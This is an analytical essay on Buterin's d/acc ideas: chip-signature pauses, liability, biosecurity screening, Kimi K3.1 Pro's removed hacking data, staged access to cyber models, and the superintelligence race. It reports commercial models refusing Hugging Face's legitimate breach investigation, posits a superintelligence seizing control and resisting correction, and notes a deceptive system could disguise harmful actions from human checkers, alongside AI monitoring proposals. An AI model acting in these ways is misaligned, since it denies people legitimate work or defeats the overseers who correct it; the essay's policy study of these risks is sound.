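Chips already sold do not contain Buterin's secure component. Suppose every new industrial chip had one from today, total compute doubled each year and nobody retired an old chip. Half the world's compute would still be outside the scheme after one year, 10 percent after 3.3 years and 1 percent after 6.6 years. Until the share fell that low, the signatures could not produce the cut Buterin wants. If superintelligence is three years away, he would need another way to stop existing machines.

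Governments could order the largest existing data centers to close. These are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But officials would then choose which ones to close, and the military could ask for the exemptions that Buterin's design tries to prevent.

Determined users would also look for ways around the new chips, such as tampering with the secure component, connecting thousands of consumer chips, or obtaining unlocked chips from a factory outside the agreement. The last would be the most serious, because a country could use those chips to run large data centers throughout a pause, but it would be difficult at first. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* calls silicon the real chokepoint, because only a few companies make the chips and one Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine crucial to producing the most advanced ones. The article cautions that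 ASML's competitors could surpass it. A pause would give countries a strong reason to help those competitors.

Industrial AI chips would need signatures from all three international bodies to keep running, so a thief who wanted to break a pause would have to steal three keys. But any one body could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign. It could threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute, and giving in might do less harm than a shutdown. It could not use this power to favor its allies, though, because their chips would stop too.

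Accidents might be more common than blackmail. If each body has an independent 1 percent chance of missing its signature in any week, the chance of at least one unplanned stop in a year is 79 percent (1 − 0.99^156). Keeping that chance below 1 percent would require each body to miss no more than about one week in 16,000. Chips could instead run for an extra month after the last valid signature, which would give the bodies time to correct a mistake but would also give a dangerous system an extra month in a real emergency.

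Requiring only two signatures would reduce both accidents and blackmail, but then one body that saw a danger could not stop the chips alone. The choice depends on whether people fear an unnecessary pause more than a failure to pause when necessary. Buterin chose three, which fits a plan for preventing an irreversible disaster, but the bodies would have to be extremely reliable before any country let its economy depend on them.

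### Who gains from new rules?

Large companies can often bear the cost of regulation more easily than their challengers. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $50 million. TechCentral.ie suggests that a slower pace would suit leading AI companies and their investors because it would keep challengers away, and that industry self-regulation could create a cartel. The White House accord illustrates this risk, since companies that meet to agree on safety standards could choose standards that only they can afford.

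Privacy law provides some evidence of this effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) studied Android's app store after the EU's data protection rules took effect. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps may have misused people's data, so losing them was not entirely harmful, but fewer new apps also meant less competition.

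SB 53 is meant to avoid this by placing its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. That protects small companies but creates another gap, because a small company with an efficient method could build a dangerous model without those duties. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the danger but burden more newcomers. Buterin's proposals avoid part of this trade-off. Liability costs a careful newcomer little until something goes wrong, although the company may have to buy insurance. The hardware pause would place little burden on newcomers until an emergency.

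In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that weak rules are the greater danger. He criticizes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks this belief rests on three false assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that being ahead makes a country safer.

On the first point, he cites a measure by which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. A country that dropped its safeguards to gain such a lead would soon lose it but still face the danger. But the gap can stay much wider in particular skills, as the July 2026 hacking test showed.

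Abiri's evidence that regulation helps innovation is weaker. In a pilot of a US framework for managing AI risks, 67 percent of participants said it streamlined their work, but the framework is voluntary, so this is little evidence of how burdensome compulsory rules would be. He also cites a study in which financial startups that joined a regulatory sandbox, a program for testing products under a regulator's supervision, raised 15 percent more money. Those startups had applied to join and received help that an ordinary company would not get. These examples show that a well-designed program can help companies, but the experience with privacy rules shows that a broad law can drive them away.

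Abiri's strongest argument is about security. He argues that deregulation gives enemies tools for spreading false information, makes biological weapons easier for small groups to obtain and encourages countries to deploy AI they cannot control. An engineered virus would also harm the country whose AI company made it possible. He therefore expects each country's rush to deregulate to make all of them less safe.

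Two versions of this argument lead to different policies. Suppose a country that drops its rules gains 2 points of advantage but causes 3 points of harm to itself and 3 to its rival. It is worse off even if it acts alone, so it should keep its rules whatever the rival does. This is closest to Abiri's view. Now suppose the harm to each is only 1.5 points. A country that drops its rules alone gains half a point overall, so each is tempted to do it, but if both do, each loses a point. In this second case, a country would need some assurance that its rivals were bound by the same limits, and a chip that stops for everyone at once could provide it.

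## Where should caution apply?

Supporters of d/acc have the most reason for caution when a technology would help attackers or give a small group lasting control, and when waiting would reduce the danger. Lamps that clean indoor air call for very little caution, while a race to build a superintelligence that acts on its own calls for the most. AI tools for protein design and hacking fall in between, and narrow precautions usually suit them better than a ban.

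### Five questions

D/acc has no official checklist for deciding where caution should apply. The list below is reconstructed from Buterin's essays and the arguments about them, and he might order it differently.

1. Does the technology help attackers more than defenders? The answer has to say whom it protects and from what, since almost anyone can claim to be defending something.
2. Does it make other dangers worse, for example by making an older weapon cheaper?
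3. Who would control it, and could other people undo that control?
4. Do the rules bind the people and governments able to do the most harm?
5. Would delay reduce the danger, or only hand the technology to someone else?

Asking the questions in this order saves effort. If a technology helps defenders, worsens no other danger and can belong to anyone, a funder can pay for it without going further. Delay comes last because it does so much harm. In 2023 Buterin called the losses from even a decade of delay "incredibly high". He still accepts it in some cases, and Bitcoinist quotes his January 2025 statement that "we also have to slow down the bad".

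Three responses fall between accelerating a technology and delaying it. A developer can release the technology without its most dangerous capability, which works if that capability can be separated from the useful ones. It can give defenders access first, which works if they can use the extra time. Lawmakers can make someone liable for harm, which works if a court can measure the harm and the defendant can pay for it. Delay suits harm that nobody could repair, but its benefit depends on what rivals do. Suppose a company holds back a dangerous model for two years. If a rival will have an equally good one in six months, the world gains only six months. If the rival waits too, and everyone else is three years behind, the world gains the full two years.

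### Lamps for cleaning indoor air

Far-ultraviolet lamps give little cause for caution on any of these questions. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from them, they do not make weapons cheaper, and anyone can own one. Their main known drawback is that they produce ozone.

A technology can be defensive and still be dangerous. Builders put asbestos into walls and ceilings partly to protect people from fire, and it later killed many of those who breathed its fibers. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, and removing the material is slow and expensive. By contrast, a school can measure the ozone from a lamp on the day of installation and switch the lamp off at once if the level is too high. It is therefore reasonable to install many lamps now, with limits on ozone, while researchers continue to study their effects.

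The design of the disinfection lamps matters too. A manufacturer might add a camera that detects when people are in the room and send the images to its own servers. The lamp would then also be a surveillance system. If the lamps also depended on those servers, one attack could turn them off in thousands of buildings. A lamp with an ordinary switch avoids both problems.

The verdict on lamps is to accelerate. The obstacle is mostly money, because lamps, like wastewater monitoring, also protect people who don't pay for them. Buterin sees a similar problem across d/acc. Big Think quotes him as saying that avoiding central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models", so he wants decentralized funding for public goods. An ordinary school budget could also pay for lamps.

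### AI tools for designing proteins

RFdiffusion is an AI tool that designs new proteins with a chosen shape or function. Big Think reports that such tools speed up vaccine development, open new approaches to genetic diseases, and let laboratories work on problems they previously could not afford to study. The same tools could also help someone design a threat.

The severity of that threat depends on what the tool designs. A toxic protein can kill people exposed to it, but it does not copy itself and spread to others. A tool that helps someone modify a whole virus could contribute to a pandemic. A rule that treated all biological AI tools alike would either burden cancer researchers for little benefit or give people working with dangerous viruses too much freedom.

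Someone who designs a protein also has to make it, usually by ordering DNA that carries the instructions. Companies that make DNA can therefore screen orders without restricting protein-design software. In November 2026, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that the United States had a national policy for such screening.

AI can weaken biosecurity screening. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) used AI to redesign known harmful proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar. Many got past the screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

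A 97 percent catch rate is good against a single order but weaker against a persistent attacker. If each order independently has a 3 percent chance of getting through, someone who submits 20 designs has a 46 percent chance of getting at least one through. But that person would probably trigger many alarms. DNA companies could catch such people much more often if they told one another about suspicious orders, though this would give their customers somewhat less privacy.

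The value of a delay depends on how much danger it removes. Suppose a new tool would lead to medicines that save 100,000 lives a year, but could also help cause a pandemic that kills 100 million people. With these invented numbers, holding the tool back for a year would save as many lives as it loses if it cut the chance of the pandemic by 0.1 percentage points. Holding back RFdiffusion would reduce the risk by much less than that because its code is already public, but holding back an unpublished tool for modifying viruses might reduce it by more.

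D/acc therefore supports publishing most protein-design tools and screening DNA orders. Developers of whole-genome models can also leave dangerous data out of the training. The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit, did this with Evo 2, an AI model of DNA it published in 2025, by excluding viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Someone with the missing data and enough skill could train the model further, so this precaution slows misuse more than it prevents it.

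### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

Moonshot tried a similar precaution with hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reports often call Kimi 3.1. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the practice tasks used later in training, but kept its general programming skills. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It planned to publish the model's weights by November 4, 2026.

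K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5 percent. Nobody outside the company has verified these results.

The precautions therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. That could matter in a long attack. If an attack takes ten steps as hard as the test's tasks, and each must succeed at the first attempt, the chance of success falls from 37 to 12 percent. But attackers can often try again, so the precautions make hacking take more attempts but do not prevent it. With two independent attempts at each step, the restricted model would complete the attack 69 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the unrestricted model with one attempt at each step.

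K3.1 Pro also outperformed its predecessor on the test, even without the missing data. The Turkish article *Ethereum kurucusundan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports Moonshot's explanation that better general programming carries over to hacking, which suggests that the two skills are only partly separable. The article also reports that the company expects open models to help people inspect old software that gets little attention.

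Anyone with suitable hardware can try to restore the missing skills by training the published model further, so a good test before publication would measure how much that costs. The precaution would hardly matter if a criminal could restore them for $10,000, whereas a cost of $10 million would stop most criminals but few governments.

Publishing the weights does not give everyone practical access, either. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes the release of a model from access to it, which also depends on computing resources, technical skill and whether the model is useful for the task. K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes, or the memory of 19 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A small hospital could not run the model itself and would have to rent access from a company, which could see its data or cut it off.

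On balance, d/acc's criteria favor publishing the model with the hacking data removed, provided that outsiders first test both the model and the cost of retraining it. Withholding the model would keep a useful defensive tool from people outside the few countries and companies with the best closed systems. But Moonshot's figures are weak evidence that the removal worked.

### Limiting uses or limiting users

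Buterin's support for Moonshot rests on the distinction he drew in October 2026 between limiting what a model can do and limiting who may use it. He considers the second far worse. A developer who reserves a capability for approved customers, rather than removing it for everyone, has to check identities, keep records and decide who deserves trust.

Vitalik Buterin is concerned about unequal access to AI as well as privacy. In his November 2026 essay, he writes that if AI turns out to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, people without it could end up like unindustrialized countries facing industrialized rivals. iProUP notes that payment barriers, identity checks and regional restrictions already limit access to the best AI tools in countries such as Argentina.

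Societies do limit who can use some dangerous things. A quarry needs a license to buy explosives, and a patient needs a doctor's prescription for morphine. These limits make sense because the same substance can be useful or dangerous depending on who has it, so the seller cannot remove the dangerous part. Buterin's rule works best when the dangerous capability can be separated from the useful ones, and the Kimi results suggest that hacking is a difficult case.

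Limits on how a technology may be used can hinder defenders, as happened after the attack on Hugging Face. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in, commercial AI models refused to process the attackers' commands and malicious code. Hugging Face completed the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, so it didn't have to send the stolen passwords and other sensitive data outside the company.

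Coin Center's account differs from Il Foglio's, which says US government restrictions kept Hugging Face from using the best models. If Coin Center is right, the obstacle was a limit on uses, a kind Buterin considers less serious. The models could not reliably tell an investigator from an attacker because both submit the same code. Coin Center lobbies for open technology, so it has a reason to highlight the case, but the problem it describes would affect any system that judges a request only by its content.

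It compares restricted AI to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American plan for encryption that the government could unlock. Criminals would not have chosen such a chip when they could get strong encryption elsewhere. The comparison is fair where an open model is as good as a closed one, but much less convincing for frontier models, because a few programmers can write an encryption program but cannot train a leading AI model.

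A third kind of limit would require customers to prove they control a server, perhaps by placing a particular file on it, before an AI model searches it for flaws. Companies that certify websites already use such checks. Customers would not have to prove their identity. This would work well for an organization testing its own website, but less well for common software, because an attacker could install the same program a hospital uses, prove control of that copy, and use any flaw found in it against the hospital.

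*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, points out that only an open-weight model can belong to its user, and suggests that this could become the difference between independence and serfdom. But once the weights are published, nobody can keep criminals from using the model. This is a reason to publish models that are no more dangerous than defenders can handle, and to decide separately who gets the stronger ones.

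China may restrict users by nationality. The Indian Express reports that shortly before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. If China and the United States both reserve such tools for their own citizens, smaller countries will have to depend on one of them or on weaker open models.

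### GPT-6 Astra and earlier access for defenders

OpenAI has limited who can use its hacking tools and what they can use them for. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI says the version it sells to the public refuses advanced hacking requests.

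Some security researchers support a more deliberate form of this policy, which they call differential access. A developer would choose who gets a cyber tool, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The developer would promote low-risk tools widely and give medium-risk ones to defenders who pass certain checks and the most dangerous ones to only a few.

Supporters of this approach consider how much other people depend on each defender and how safely it can use the tool. The maintainers of a popular program rank high on both. A rural water plant may be essential to its town but lack the staff to keep a powerful tool safe, so it needs a security company's help or a less dangerous version. Supporters also criticize developers who think only about misuse, because defenders fall behind if a company withholds a tool from everyone while attackers get something similar elsewhere.

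The best case for limiting users is that a temporary restriction lets defenders make repairs first, which can protect ordinary people without giving all of them a tool for attack. For example, if the maintainers of a common web browser get early access from a developer, they can find and fix flaws for billions of people, none of whom have to prove their identity.

Buterin's objection is strongest when access itself is the benefit. If only approved scientists could use the best AI for research, people without approval would fall behind even if nobody attacked them. Most people have no use for hacking tools but do want secure computers. Differential access could provide that security, but only if developers include defenders in poorer countries.

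The restrictions should also have an end date, or an emergency measure could become a permanent business advantage. By December 3, 2026, Mowshowitz was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model (*AI #197*, 2026). Once a newer model arrives, or an open one matches the restricted capability, restricting the old model protects fewer people. A developer could promise to widen access on a fixed date unless an independent test showed a specific danger.

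Mowshowitz gives a reason not to remove the restrictions too early. He expects AI to gain abilities that nobody considered in advance, and thinks some could have terrifying consequences, especially without the large lead of closed American models. The December encryption warnings show the benefit of such a lead, since companies could tell the government about a problem before criminals had the same tools. This only helps if the companies choose to share what they find.

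D/acc principles support releasing the strongest cyber models in stages, to defenders first, with access limits that expire. They support this only with reservations, because a company that decides who gets protection gains power over everyone who needs it.

### When defense and decentralization conflict

The conflict is clearest when a few people could protect everyone else. Suppose 10,000 hospitals, utilities and local governments need to test their software. If each gets the strongest model and independently has a 0.1 percent chance of letting a criminal use it, at least one leak is almost certain. If only 100 security teams get the model, at the same risk per team, and each tests 100 organizations, the chance of a leak falls to about 9.5 percent and all 10,000 organizations still get tested.

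The 100 teams are clearly better for defense but worrying for decentralization, because they would know the weaknesses of every hospital and utility. A government that controlled the teams could use those weaknesses for spying. A criminal who broke into one team's files could attack 100 organizations, so concentrating access also creates the kind of shared failure that d/acc tries to avoid.

Some compromises would reduce the conflict. The teams could work for several countries and companies, delete their results once an organization has fixed its flaws, and carry insurance against leaks. Organizations could choose their own testers. But hiring more teams from more countries also increases the chance of a leak, so some of the conflict would remain.

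OpenAI would make this decision today, because it controls the model. It knows the most about what the model can do, but it also gains from choosing its own customers. The organizations should decide whether to accept a test, since the secrets are theirs. They cannot properly decide how widely to spread the model, because a leak would also harm people who had no part in the decision. Only a legislature can set rules that bind all of them, but a national legislature does not represent a hospital abroad.

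The "democratic" part of d/acc offers guidance on how to make the decision. People should be able to read the rules for choosing the teams, challenge a refusal and replace those who choose badly. This principle does not determine how much added risk of a leak is worth accepting for more dispersed power. People who fear criminals more than governments will choose fewer teams than people who fear governments more.

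### A race to autonomous superintelligence

The case for caution is strongest when companies race to build a superintelligence that pursues goals on its own. It could aid both attack and defense, and nobody knows which it would aid more. It could also speed up the design of other weapons. If it took control and resisted correction, nobody could regain control, and if it perfectly obeyed a few people, others might never be able to remove them from power. Current laws do little to restrain the armed forces that might use it.

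If one company delays alone, a rival could take the lead, but a joint delay would give everyone time to prepare. The delay should therefore be joint and rely on the liability rules and hardware limits that Buterin supports, while companies continue to build AI that works as a tool.

Engineers call an AI system "agentic" when it can pursue a goal through many steps without waiting for a person's decision. According to Big Think, Buterin complained in August 2025 that developers try to make AI "as 'agentic' as possible" when giving people more ways to control it would improve both results and safety. The Japanese journalist 林田 reports in *イーサリアム創設者ブテリン氏、仮想通貨とAIの統合論を公表* that in February 2026 Buterin described software that could help someone check a financial transaction before approving it. The AI model runs on the user's own computer, so she doesn't have to trust a website to tell her what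 the transaction will do, and she still makes the final decision.

This fits what Buterin calls "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and helps people coordinate without taking away their freedom to act. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) summarizes an interview on the subject.

Human control takes more time as AI systems act faster. If a system takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking an hour's work takes more than eight hours. If only one action in a hundred could do serious or irreversible harm, and software reliably identifies those actions, the checks take five minutes. Keeping AI as a tool is therefore practical only if people can tell in advance which actions they need to check. A very capable, deceptive system could make a harmful action look routine.

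Buterin's claim that human control improves results is plausible for work that depends on a person's taste or aims, such as illustration. It is less plausible for tasks with a clear right answer, where waiting for a person only slows the machine. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", quoted by thezvi, observes that organizations tend to hand more of their operations to AI, whatever their original goal, because doing so has predicted success so well.

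The same post describes a proposal from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who also wants people to stay in control. He would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and keep those with human goals more capable than those without. Mowshowitz thinks this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and says Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Not building superintelligence is the only plan Mowshowitz knows of that neither hands over control nor leads to something at least as bad.

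Keeping AI as a tool also does not solve the problem of tyranny, because a dictator's surveillance system could obey him at every step. An AI system's owner can still misuse it unless other people can refuse, inspect or replace the system.

According to *Open Thread 462* on Astral Codex Ten, California Governor Newsom is considering a special legislative session to pass his recommendations on AI. The post supports a cap on the speed of automated research and development, though the governor lists it only as a vague possibility. Such a cap would slow the use of AI to design better AI, where a small lead can grow fastest. It could bind the leading companies that work in California, but not foreign governments or the US military, so it would do the most good as a first step toward an agreement that also bound them.

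### How other approaches would decide

The precautionary principle is an older guide to dangerous technologies than d/acc. A mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, holds that uncertainty about serious or irreversible damage does not justify postponing cost-effective protection. D/acc is compatible with this version. A stronger version would make developers show that a technology is safe before anyone uses it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the strong version forbids every option, because doing nothing can also cause serious harm. For example, keeping air-cleaning lamps out of schools until their safety is certain would expose children to more infections.

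Scientists took another approach with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked researchers to voluntarily halt certain experiments. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to replace most of the moratorium with safeguards matched to each experiment's risk. For some work, researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

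The table applies these approaches to the five cases. The verdicts for the precautionary principle, Asilomar and e/acc are inferences from their general positions.

| Case | D/acc | Strong precautionary principle | Asilomar | E/acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cleaning lamps | Install widely and measure ozone | Wait for long-term evidence of safety | Use under limits that experts set | Install widely |
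| Protein-design tools | Publish most and screen DNA orders | Withhold until developers show they are safe | Match safeguards to the risk of each project | Publish |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Publish without hacking data, after outside tests | Withhold the weights | Pause while researchers agree on tests | Publish with all capabilities |
| Strongest cyber models | Give defenders temporary early access | Keep them unreleased | Let specialists set conditions for access | Sell them widely |
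| Race to superintelligence | Delay jointly and build tools | Stop | Pause, then agree on safeguards | Go faster |

Asilomar comes closest to d/acc, because both allow useful work to continue with safeguards. But it had advantages that efforts to govern AI lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many of those laboratories depended on public grants, and scientists expected to resume work soon. The organizers also left biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was building a secret program to make them. Asilomar therefore worked fairly well for cooperative scientists but did not bind those able to do the most harm.

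Big Think argues that both Asilomar and the precautionary principle assume a trustworthy authority, and that d/acc suits a time of low trust in institutions. It cites Pew surveys in which the share of Americans who trust the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time fell from 73 percent in 1958 to 17 percent in 2025. This argument is strongest for the lamps, which people can buy and test without trusting a central authority. It is weak for superintelligence, because Buterin's own proposals rely on courts to judge liability and on three international bodies to authorize AI chips.
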